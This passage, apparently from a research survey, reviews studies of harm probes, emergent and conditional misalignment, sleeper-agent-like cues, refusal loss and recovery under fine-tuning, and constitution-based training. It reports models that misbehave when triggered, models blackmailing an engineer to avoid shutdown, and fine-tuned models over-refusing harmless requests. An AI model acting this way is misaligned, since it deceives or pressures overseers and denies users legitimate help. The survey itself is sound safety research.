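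The two studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted correct classifications at a fixed threshold, while AUROC depends only on whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. Suppose a probe calls a request harmful if it scores above 0.5, but on a new dataset the harmful requests all score 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.1. The probe would miss every harmful request, yet its AUROC would be a perfect 1. Aziz and colleagues found roughly this kind of shift between languages. Some of the failures may therefore reflect badly placed thresholds rather than missing information.

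The positive results are still uncertain. Llorente-Saguer did not compare harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and probes have done much worse in studies that did. The harmfulness direction he found also depended on how he read the activations. Taking the maximum activation across the tokens of a request gave one direction, and taking the activation at the last token of the prompt gave another. The two were about 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless requests well. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests under one way of reading the activations, which need not be the feature the model uses.

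Probes can also work well enough for practical monitoring, and Google DeepMind uses them to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing designs failed when inputs changed from short to long, and that working across a broad range of inputs required both new designs and varied training data. A monitor can be useful even if it relies on features the model ignores, so its success is weak evidence about the model's dispositions.

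Asking a model for a judgement can change the internal signal being measured. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that probes detect malicious inputs in unfamiliar datasets better when each input is followed by an instruction to classify it. Even an instruction with no meaningful criterion improved the ranking. A signal found this way may therefore be stronger than any present when the model is simply answering the user.

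*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested a probe on encoded requests. The probe passed a standard shuffled-label test on fourteen encodings, but only two remained when it was also compared with inputs that no model could have decoded. The researchers withdrew a separate attempt to use a probe to find out whether encoding destroys the recognition of harm or only stops the model from using it.

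A reliable signal can also go unused. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect signs that a model was about to state something false, but steering with the same signal did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the components that normally carry refusal, then found that amplifying the harm signal up to twentyfold did not restore refusals. This shows that the harm signal needs those components to produce a refusal, but the signal may still contribute to refusals in an intact model.

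The most serious objection is that recognising harm is not the same as being disposed to avoid it. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm signal was about as easy to read in base models, which had not gone through safety training, and in models from which others had removed refusal, as in ordinary chat models. AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between the models with refusal removed and the ordinary chat models. Models can thus represent harmfulness without any tendency to refuse because of it. This is unsurprising, since predicting the text of crime novels, court reports and safety manuals requires some grasp of what is dangerous.

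*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether the harm signal contributes to refusal in Olmo 3 7B. For 42 pairs of matched requests, it copied parts of the model's activations from one request to the other. Copying the harm signal changed the model's tendency to refuse. Copying more and more of the model's other moral information kept changing its moral judgements but had little further effect on refusal. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral information.

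The moral information also formed earlier, during pretraining, and safety training adjusted it rather than rebuilding it. The refusal direction mostly formed after pretraining. When Reblitz-Richardson removed that direction, the model stopped refusing but its moral judgements hardly changed. This pattern may not hold across models, since a similar test suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B draws on a broader range of moral content, and the results for Qwen were unclear.

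If the result for Olmo holds up, harm influences that model's refusals, so the value is not missing in the strictest sense. A narrow harm signal that produces refusal would count as an untriggered value when a wording fails to activate it. The value would be limited, though, because the model's refusals would not depend on most of the distinctions it can make between right and wrong.

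## Fine-tuning experiments that suppress, overwrite or restore behaviour

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to find out what a model has kept. They can teach it a behaviour, train that behaviour away, and then look for conditions that bring it back. The best-documented cases reverse the problem of the reworded request, because the behaviour that returns is bad. The model generally behaves well, but a cue makes it misbehave.

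### Misalignment that returns with its cue

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws when users asked for ordinary programming help. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis, lying and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, because the training data contained none of the broader misbehaviour.

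In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies for the misbehaviour caused by training on bad data: mixing the bad data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that excuses the bad behaviour. All three made the models look safe, or nearly safe, on the usual test questions. But the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the bad training data, a pattern the researchers call *conditional misalignment*.

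In the main test of mixed data, the researchers combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. The questions came either on their own or with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. The instruction did not ask for anything harmful.

| Model | Insecure code in training data (%) | Misaligned answers, plain questions (%) | Misaligned answers, coding format (%) |
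|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | Under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | Under 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who tested only with plain questions would have concluded that even a small amount of harmless data had solved the problem. For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20 to 90 per cent made little difference to either column, so the format of the question mattered far more than the amount of insecure code.

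The cue can also be a topic. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison if and only if they included fish. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of questions in the coding format, about ten times the rate for plain questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. However, 0.41 per cent is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions, in each of three training runs). The corrective training removed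 nearly all of the misbehaviour in both formats, and the evidence that some survived is much weaker than in the mixed-data experiment.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds to every training example a sentence that makes the bad behaviour seem called for. Because the prompt accounts for the behaviour, training should put less pressure on the model to change in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a small set of answers that matched the life of Adolf Hitler, all written in an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation said Hitler in 31 per cent of answers, while seven of ten models trained with inoculation did so in at most 1 per cent. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character in role-play, almost every answer gave Hitler's name.

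An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in some models. This instruction means the opposite of the inoculation prompt but shares most of its words. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only very similar prompts had any effect, so it is hard to predict how wide a range of prompts will trigger the persona.

Shared words probably explain only part of why some prompts bring back suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produce just before the model answers. Prompts with activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt tended to bring back more of the behaviour, and this similarity predicted the effect better than textual similarity did. The choice rule from memory research depends on this kind of similarity, which researchers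 can measure directly in a language model instead of guessing it from the wording.

### How far the comparison with renewal goes

The experiment with 10,000 corrective examples follows the ABA design used to study renewal in animals. The model learned to misbehave while writing code, learned to behave well in conversation, and misbehaved again, though rarely, when features of the coding context returned.

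The mixed-data experiment is a weaker parallel, although its effect was larger. The model was trained on good and bad examples in the same period, so there was no earlier learning for later training to suppress. This is more like an animal learning from the start that a tone predicts a shock in one room but not in another.

The comparison between plain questions and the coding format also lacks the ABC design, which shows that an animal's response can return merely because the animal has left the extinction context. Plain questions resemble the corrective conversations, and the coding format resembles the insecure code. A difference in behaviour between the two formats could therefore come from leaving the context of the corrective conversations or from returning to that of the insecure code.

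The behaviour that returns also differs. A rat freezes again, as it originally learned to do. The fine-tuned models had learned to write insecure code, but the cue brought out bad advice and extreme opinions on many subjects. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour both in general and in response to features of the training data, and that the remedies mostly reduce the general change.

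Models also lack spontaneous recovery even when they learn from examples in a prompt, with their weights fixed. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) gave small transformer networks sequences that imitated conditioning and extinction, followed by a delay. Some types of network extinguished the response almost completely, but none recovered it after the delay. In one network, the response seemed to recover by about 8 per cent, but this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for a cue that had never appeared and for sequence positions outside the training range.

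*ContextLift* (2026) is a closer counterpart to carrying out extinction in several contexts. To reduce conditional misalignment, it places safety examples in the contexts of the fine-tuning data instead of adding them in their usual form. Contexts taken from everyday conversations achieved about three quarters of the improvement over plain copies. Contexts from the fine-tuning data then removed more than half of the misalignment that remained. Variety seems to help a great deal, but it helps more when it includes the context in which the model learned the bad behaviour.

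### When the training prompt confounds the test

These findings create a problem for research on how fine-tuning generalises. If researchers add the same sentence to every training example and find less bad behaviour when they test the model without it, the model may still have learned the behaviour but tied it to the sentence. Removing the sentence makes the test less like the training, which could weaken the behaviour whatever the sentence said. The result alone therefore does not show that the sentence prevented the model from learning the behaviour.

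Dubiński and colleagues cite concurrent work that makes this argument about inoculation prompting. In some of those experiments, training with a fixed prompt suppressed a behaviour in tests without that prompt, even when the prompt was unrelated to the behaviour. Good traits can disappear in the same way, so the effect does not depend on the prompt excusing the behaviour. A fair experiment therefore needs a comparison model trained with an irrelevant fixed prompt, and tests of every model with and without its training prompt. Training with many rewordings of the prompt should also make behaviour less dependent on it, although in the cited work this often brought back the bad behaviour along with the good.

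### Training that selects between policies

A cue can also determine whether further training helps or hurts. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which training on a task under one label ruined performance on the same task under a different label.

The researchers put one of two tags, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice science question. They then fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters equally often. "Alice" answers questions with tag A correctly and refuses those with tag B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was using. After this stage, the model used each policy about half of the time and answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly under either tag.

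Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers only on questions with tag A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent. On the same questions with tag B, it fell from 40 per cent to zero, because the model now answered as Alice almost every time. Training on tag B had the opposite effect. The model still had the knowledge it needed for the questions with tag B, since it could answer them when they carried tag A.

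Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + wₙπₙ(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, each πᵢ is a separate policy, and wᵢ is that policy's share of the mixture. In an idealised version, the policies stay fixed and reinforcement learning changes only their shares. Each share depends on a score, and the score changes at the rate

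wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

where rᵢ is the reward that policy i earns on the training tasks. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5, and that on tag A Alice is right 60 per cent of the time and Bob never is. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Once Bob's share is down to 0.01, its score falls at a rate of only about 0.006. Bob therefore fades out of the model's behaviour, but its share never quite reaches zero.

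The result was similar for three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and when two different collections of questions replaced the tags. In a larger version with six tags and twenty policies, the researchers rewarded correct answers under three tags. Accuracy rose to about 60 per cent for those and fell to zero for the other three. In another version, the tags were years. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026 fixed each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who repaired each failure as it appeared would have faced a similar one the following year.

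The ability to answer B questions is untriggered in the model as a whole but missing from Alice's policy. The model still has the ability, in Bob's policy and in the knowledge that both policies share. Alice's policy never included answering B questions, so tag B has nothing there to trigger. A safety-trained model could likewise contain one policy that refuses harmful requests generally and another that refuses them only when they are phrased as commands, and training on commands alone would not favour the first.

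The experiment shows only that training can work in this way. The researchers created and labelled the policies, and they say their models may not closely resemble natural failures. Ordinary training may change the policies themselves as well as their shares. Barzdukas and colleagues describe earlier models built in similar ways. "Password-locked" models performed badly until they received a password, and "sleeper agents" kept a hidden bad behaviour through safety training that never included its trigger.

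### Harm recognition after refusal has gone

Other experiments start with a model that refuses and then overwrite the refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Afterwards, the models answered between 97 and 98.5 per cent of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test.

The researchers then trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, using activations from before and after the fine-tuning. In the later layers, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.97 in all three models after fine-tuning, nearly the same as before. The activations still contained the information needed to recognise harmful requests, although the fine-tuned models almost never refused them.

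Tian and colleagues caution that their result shows that harm can still be read from the activations, but not that the original safety mechanism survived. They trained a new probe for each version of a model, so if fine-tuning changed how the model represents harm, the new probe would have adapted to the change. A stricter test would apply the original model's probe to the altered model without retraining the probe.

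Even that test would not show that a value had survived, because base models without safety training also have a readable harm signal. The finding is only evidence against the idea that the altered models no longer recognised harm.

The altered models could still refuse requests. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers to about 95 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that sounded alarming from 4.3 to 59 per cent. The harmful requests concerned malicious code and the harmless ones covered a wider range of subjects, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the models refused harmful requests less often and harmless ones more often after fine-tuning, so their refusals are unlikely to have depended on recognising harm.

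A fine-tuned model can also begin to refuse and then provide harmful content anyway. One model did this on 22 of 32 requests for which its probability of opening with a refusal was at least 90 per cent. It still had the habit of opening with an apology but had lost whatever normally makes the rest of the answer safe.

### Refusals that are easily learned and easily lost

One reason for this fragility may be that models learn formulaic refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected two chat models' answers to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1 per cent of the answers to harmless instructions, but in more than 20 per cent of the answers to harmful ones. For Llama 3 8B, half of the answers to harmful instructions began with the same phrase.

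The researchers argue that such stock refusals are *outliers* among a model's possible responses. They are improbable given the model's other habits of language, and they hardly vary with the request. To test this, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful instructions with either a fixed refusal, an unrelated but fluent fixed sentence, or a natural reply that explained what was wrong with the particular request. The model learned the two fixed responses about equally fast. Within roughly 100 training steps, it reproduced either almost perfectly, including for harmful instructions it had not seen.

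The natural replies never reached this level, but that was almost inevitable because the measure counted overlap with the exact words of the sample answer. A model can match a fixed sentence perfectly but can only approximate a reply written for one request. The comparison between the two fixed sentences is more informative. Training also included harmless instructions with ordinary answers. If the model continued to answer those normally, it must have used some difference between harmful and harmless instructions that it could already detect, and learned to give a new response based on it. It learned a meaningless response as readily as a refusal, so learning refusals quickly is poor evidence that a model has learned to care about harm.

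The researchers then tested whether the refusals lasted through further training. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,000 harmful instructions with safe replies and 9,000 harmless ones, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer at each stage.

| Model | Safe replies in training | After safety training (%) | After further harmless training (%) | Rise (points) |
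|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural replies | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural replies | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural replies | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 |

Natural replies left every model safer at both stages. The evidence that they make safety last longer is weaker, because only Llama lost clearly less safety with them. Mistral lost about as much with either kind of reply, and Qwen lost slightly more with natural ones. Much of the final advantage of natural replies comes from the models already being safer at the first stage.

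Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also measured how improbable each model's safe replies were according to the original pretrained model. More improbable replies tended to go with greater losses of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 in the separate experiments but only 0.28 when all results were combined. They treat improbability as a rough predictor of forgetting and do not claim that it is the cause.

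However, we would expect harmless training to cause this forgetting if refusals are a thin layer of learned responses. The 10,000 harmless instructions did not train the models to help with harmful requests, but a tendency to answer every request helpfully was apparently enough to displace the refusals.

### Restoring refusals with a few examples

If fine-tuning has only suppressed a disposition, a little retraining should restore it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every request in a set of harmful instructions before a short fine-tuning run and none afterwards. The researchers then trained it on ten harmful instructions with refusals written by the original model, and its safety score returned to about 99 per cent.

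In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one example for most models. The example, which an algorithm chose from 256 candidates, was a short refusal of a general question about getting round security. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original model (%) | After harmful fine-tuning (%) | After one refusal example (%) |
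|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

GPT-4.1 lost some of its safety after training on database queries and answered 12.4 per cent of the harmful requests. Further training on ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts, brought the rate back to zero.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on any one of three general refusals reduced harmful answers from 95.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less, but fine-tuning it on a refusal about malware left 16.4 per cent. Zhang, He and colleagues found that one general example changes the weights in nearly the same direction as a large set of safety examples would. This explains why one example can replace many, but leaves open whether the fine-tuning restores an old disposition or creates a new habit of refusing.

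The idealised mixture of policies suggests how a single example could have so much effect. Suppose a refusing policy has kept a 1 per cent share of the mixture, and no other policy in it would produce the sample refusal. In supervised training, the push towards the refusing policy is proportional to 1 minus its share, or 0.99, so it is strongest when the policy has almost disappeared. In reinforcement learning, the push is proportional to the share, because the model has to produce a refusal before it can receive a reward for one. A suppressed policy could therefore return almost at once through examples but only slowly through rewards. This calculation assumes that a refusing policy has survived, which is still in question.

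Several details of the one-example experiment fit new learning just as well. All three models in the table answered fewer harmful requests afterwards than they had originally, so the example did more than restore their earlier behaviour. The researchers checked that the models could still write database queries, solve mathematical problems and summarise conversations, but none of these tasks sounds harmful, so they would not have revealed an increase in over-refusal. Recovery was also about as quick after a lot of harmful training as after a little, whereas a fading trace should take longer to restore the more it has been overwritten.

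Rapid recovery can come from an irrelevant feature of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could almost instantly reverse emergent misalignment, but most of this effect depended on differences in response length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. The steady performance on other tasks makes this explanation less likely for the one-example result, but length should still be checked when the example is a brief refusal of a harmful question.

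### Comparisons with models that never learned

Both refusal experiments compared the repaired model with the original one, whereas a savings test needs a model that never had safety training.

The experiments on outliers give a rough substitute, because they began with pretrained models. After 1,000 fixed refusals, those models still gave harmful answers to between 24 and 49 per cent of requests, compared with between 0 and 16 per cent for the chat models in the one-example experiment after a single refusal. The chat models seem to have needed far fewer examples, but the two studies used different test questions, judges, training settings and versions of the models. The chat models had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which could make a single example more effective even if no disposition to refuse harm had survived.

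Researchers have made better comparisons for other kinds of learning. Savings, the faster relearning of forgotten material, are an old finding in artificial networks. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the idea to Ebbinghaus and to Tulving and Pearlstone, and notes that studies of small networks in the 1980s and 1990s found that training on unrelated associations could restore forgotten ones. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) points out that studies have used quite different baselines, including the learner's own earlier progress, new associations and models never trained on the material.

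*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that left out some of the rules. When the researchers returned to the full grammar early enough, the network relearned most of the missing rules much faster than an untrained network learned them. After long fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared.

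Some trace of the missing rules probably survived for a while during fine-tuning. General knowledge of the grammar may explain part of the network's early advantage over an untrained network, which also lacked the rules that fine-tuning left in place. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the network kept practising those remaining rules during the long fine-tuning and still lost its advantage. The result also means that suppression and erasure can be successive stages of the same process.

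*Lost but not erased* (2026) ran a similar test on speech models; the test was inspired by adopted children who forget their first language. The models learned one language, switched to another and then returned to the first, where they reached a set accuracy sooner than comparison models did. The researchers also swapped layers between the two kinds of model to find where the advantage came from.

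Zheng and colleagues tested for surviving knowledge without a second model. They trained a model on invented facts about 100,000 people, such as birthdays and universities, and taught it to answer questions about them. When it started a second task, learning about new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It answered about 96 per cent correctly even at the end of the second task. Questions about one invented person contain no information about another's birthday, so the retraining could only have restored access to what the model already knew.

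The same method does not work for refusal, because a model can learn a general rule from ten refusals and apply it to requests it has never seen. Success on new requests therefore does not show that the rule was already there. The factual experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can hide knowledge, but the safety experiment in the same paper had no untrained comparison, so it is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning hides values.

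Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, shows why the comparison matters. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) measured how easily image classifiers recovered an unlearned category, and subtracted the score of a model that had never been trained on that category. In many cases, the unlearned model still scored higher. On one harder dataset it often did not, although some of the models had looked recoverable before the subtraction. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gave image classifiers five examples of an unlearned category. Models from two unlearning methods recovered sooner than retrained models, while those from a third did not recover within the trial. In *UNO* (2025), which studied image generators, the unlearned models recovered more than the comparison model on pictures of faces and less on handwritten digits.

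Sentence structure also affects relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) trained language models to forget certain material, then trained them on texts that did not contain it. With all three unlearning methods, the forgotten material returned more strongly after training on texts with a similar sentence structure than on texts about a related topic. A savings test for refusal should therefore vary the grammar of the retraining examples. If refusals of harmful questions return only after training on questions, the model may be relearning a response to that form of request.

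Researchers can also check a retrained model's internal activity for traces of earlier training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature, linked to toxic characters, that contributes to emergent misalignment. When the researchers retrained a misaligned coding model on good health advice, the feature became less active but stayed above its original level. An equivalent test for refusal would track the original model's harm and refusal signals, without refitting them, through harmful fine-tuning and recovery. It would compare the results with those from a model that learned to refuse for the first time.

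## Training meant to carry values into new situations

Most of the repairs described so far add training examples. Developers can write refusals in varied grammar, or in the same mix of styles as the rest of their data, and the model then does better on those forms. But nobody can list every form a harmful request might take. If narrow examples make safe behaviour depend on the cues they contain, developers could instead teach the principle behind the examples and the reasons for it, and hope the model applies it to cases the examples don't cover.

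Anthropic takes this approach with its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, covers its mainline, general-access models, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the document in training, so researchers can test whether explanations change what a model does.

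### Reasons and demonstrations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure in the Claude 4 models. In a fictional scenario, a model working as an autonomous agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Nearly all of the safety training at that time consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar agentic setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

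Another of their results suggests that the trained disposition was narrow. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name has nothing to do with the harm, so it seems to have worked as a training cue.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI declined to do anything unethical. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. The AI in these examples still declined, but it considered the reasons more fully. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when every dataset had the same number of examples, so the difference did not come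 from the amount of data.

In a third dataset, which looked quite unlike the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The conversations also improved the model's score on a broader assessment of its behaviour, but the scenarios did not. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

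These experiments are good evidence that training on reasons can improve conduct in a new setting. They don't show exactly what the model learned from the reasons, because a rewritten answer may also be more careful or detailed. They also don't show that the model failed to recognise blackmail before the training. In one earlier example, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, then went ahead on the grounds that its assigned goal mattered more. A value against blackmail seems to have been outweighed or missing in that case, rather than untriggered.

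Kutasov and colleagues also varied the training context by adding descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to conversations used in reinforcement learning, without changing what the user asked. The tools were never useful, but the model improved somewhat faster on the tests of autonomous behaviour. This resembles carrying out extinction in several rooms, because only the surroundings of the lesson changed.

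### Teaching principles through documents

Midtraining applies the same idea earlier, before a model learns to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues generated stories about AIs that behaved well and documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, that discussed Claude's constitution. They trained a model on these and then on ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models trained on the documents also continued to behave better than one that was not during reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

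Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less. The researchers think this suggests the models had partly internalised the content, not just memorised it, but larger sets of documents could have improved recall and reduced blackmail independently. Models also answered questions about values differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. At least some of what they had learned seems to have been knowledge about a character called Claude.

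Chloe Li and colleagues developed a similar method in *Model Spec midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave. Baines and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. In one, midtraining documents linked liking cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and fine-tuning then taught some of the models to favour cream cheese. The experiment tested whether the documents determined which broader value a model learned from the same examples.

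Documents about America might make a model more pro-American by themselves. Baines and colleagues therefore calculated whether documents and examples had more effect together than their separate effects would add up to:

interaction = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T measures how strongly the model shows the trait. Suppose T is 0.3 with neither the documents nor the examples, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. The interaction is zero, because each adds 0.1. If T is instead 0.7 with both, the interaction is 0.2, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the examples. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability (0.20) showed almost none for America (0.01).

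The method worked much better in the other experiment, which tested autonomous agents for misbehaviour. The table shows the percentages of misaligned behaviour that Li and colleagues reported and, in brackets, those that Baines and colleagues measured on the same published models.

| Model | Neither kind of training | Fine-tuning on the spec | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54 (51) | 14 (14) | 7 (11) |
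| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 (67) | 48 (48) | 5 (3) |

Baines and colleagues then trained their own versions and swapped some of the fine-tuning examples for ones that went against the spec. Replacing 2 per cent of the examples raised misbehaviour in the midtrained Qwen2.5 from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in a model without midtraining. Replacing 20 per cent raised the midtrained model's rate to 67 per cent, no better than the original. Midtraining reduced the effect of a few bad examples, but fine-tuning could still change the model's motives.

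### A stress test with a fictional charter

Their main experiment, published in September 2026, used the invented world of trading ships described earlier. The model has to assign a crew to each voyage. A seven-clause charter determines the choice from facts such as the crew's skill and how many voyages it has made that year, and never mentions cost. The model's motive could be to follow the charter or to choose the cheapest crew.

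Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, gave them basic assistant training, and fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In some versions, they replaced 164 of the assignments (2 per cent) with ones in which the two conflicted and the training answer was the cheapest crew. The table shows how often the models later followed the charter when it conflicted with profit.

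| Model | Charter documents (tokens) | No conflicting examples (%) | 2% favour profit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 37 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 43 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65 | 9 |

The documents clearly influenced what models learned from ambiguous examples, but 164 examples removed nearly all of that influence. Using five times as many documents hardly helped.

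Once the examples that put profit above the charter are included, the profit motive explains all 8,192 choices, while the charter explains only 98 per cent of them. Suppose a dispatcher who follows the charter mistakenly picks the cheapest crew in one conflict out of 100, while a profit-seeker always picks it. Each of these examples then shifts the odds towards profit by a factor of 100, so three would cancel out a million-to-one initial preference for the charter. Models don't literally calculate odds like this, but training favours whatever explains every example. This is a problem for developers, who can't easily guarantee that a large training set contains no such examples.

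The reverse experiment gave a less one-sided result. After midtraining on documents about profit, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent of conflicts. When 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, it chose the cheapest crew in 46 per cent and followed the charter in 38 per cent. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed in both directions, but this model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than it followed the charter. A comparison model given the same fine-tuning without the profit documents followed the charter in 77 per cent of conflicts.

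The researchers also tested whether midtraining could cover rules that fine-tuning left out. This time, every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, but the correct choice depended on only five of the seven clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On the two missing clauses, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

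Even this improvement depended partly on worked examples, which made up about half of the midtraining documents and each covered a particular assignment. Replacing the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions reduced the benefit in both models. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, with ambiguous fine-tuning, removing the worked examples for all the clauses lowered charter-following from 65 to 37 per cent, still above the 22 per cent for a model that had read nothing about the charter.

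In a second invented setting, training on some rules weakened others. Models were given text about a fictional version of the programming language Python, then trained on examples that used four of its unusual rules and omitted four others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the omitted rules fell from 75 to 50 per cent during this training, and Gemma 4 12B's fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The examples never contradicted the omitted rules, but the models may have learned from their absence that programs do not use them.

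These results may not apply directly to refusals. Most conditions had a single training run, and commercial developers may use better methods. The charter is a rather arbitrary set of rules about invented crews, whereas a model learns about real harm from a vast range of pretraining text, which could make a disposition to avoid harm harder to displace.

### Knowing a rule and following it

One GLM-4.5-Air model followed the charter in 90 per cent of conflicts and another followed it in 13 per cent, but they gave almost the same answers in conversation, so a developer who only interviewed them would have missed the difference. They knew the charter's clauses about equally well, listed its criteria equally often when asked how to choose a crew, and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit in questions about other situations.

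The charter may be an untriggered value in the second model. Wording alone cannot explain the failure, because both models took the same assignment test. But the 164 examples may have connected this kind of assignment to profit while leaving a preference for the charter that other situations can activate. The conversations fit that explanation, although a model can state a preference without acting on it.

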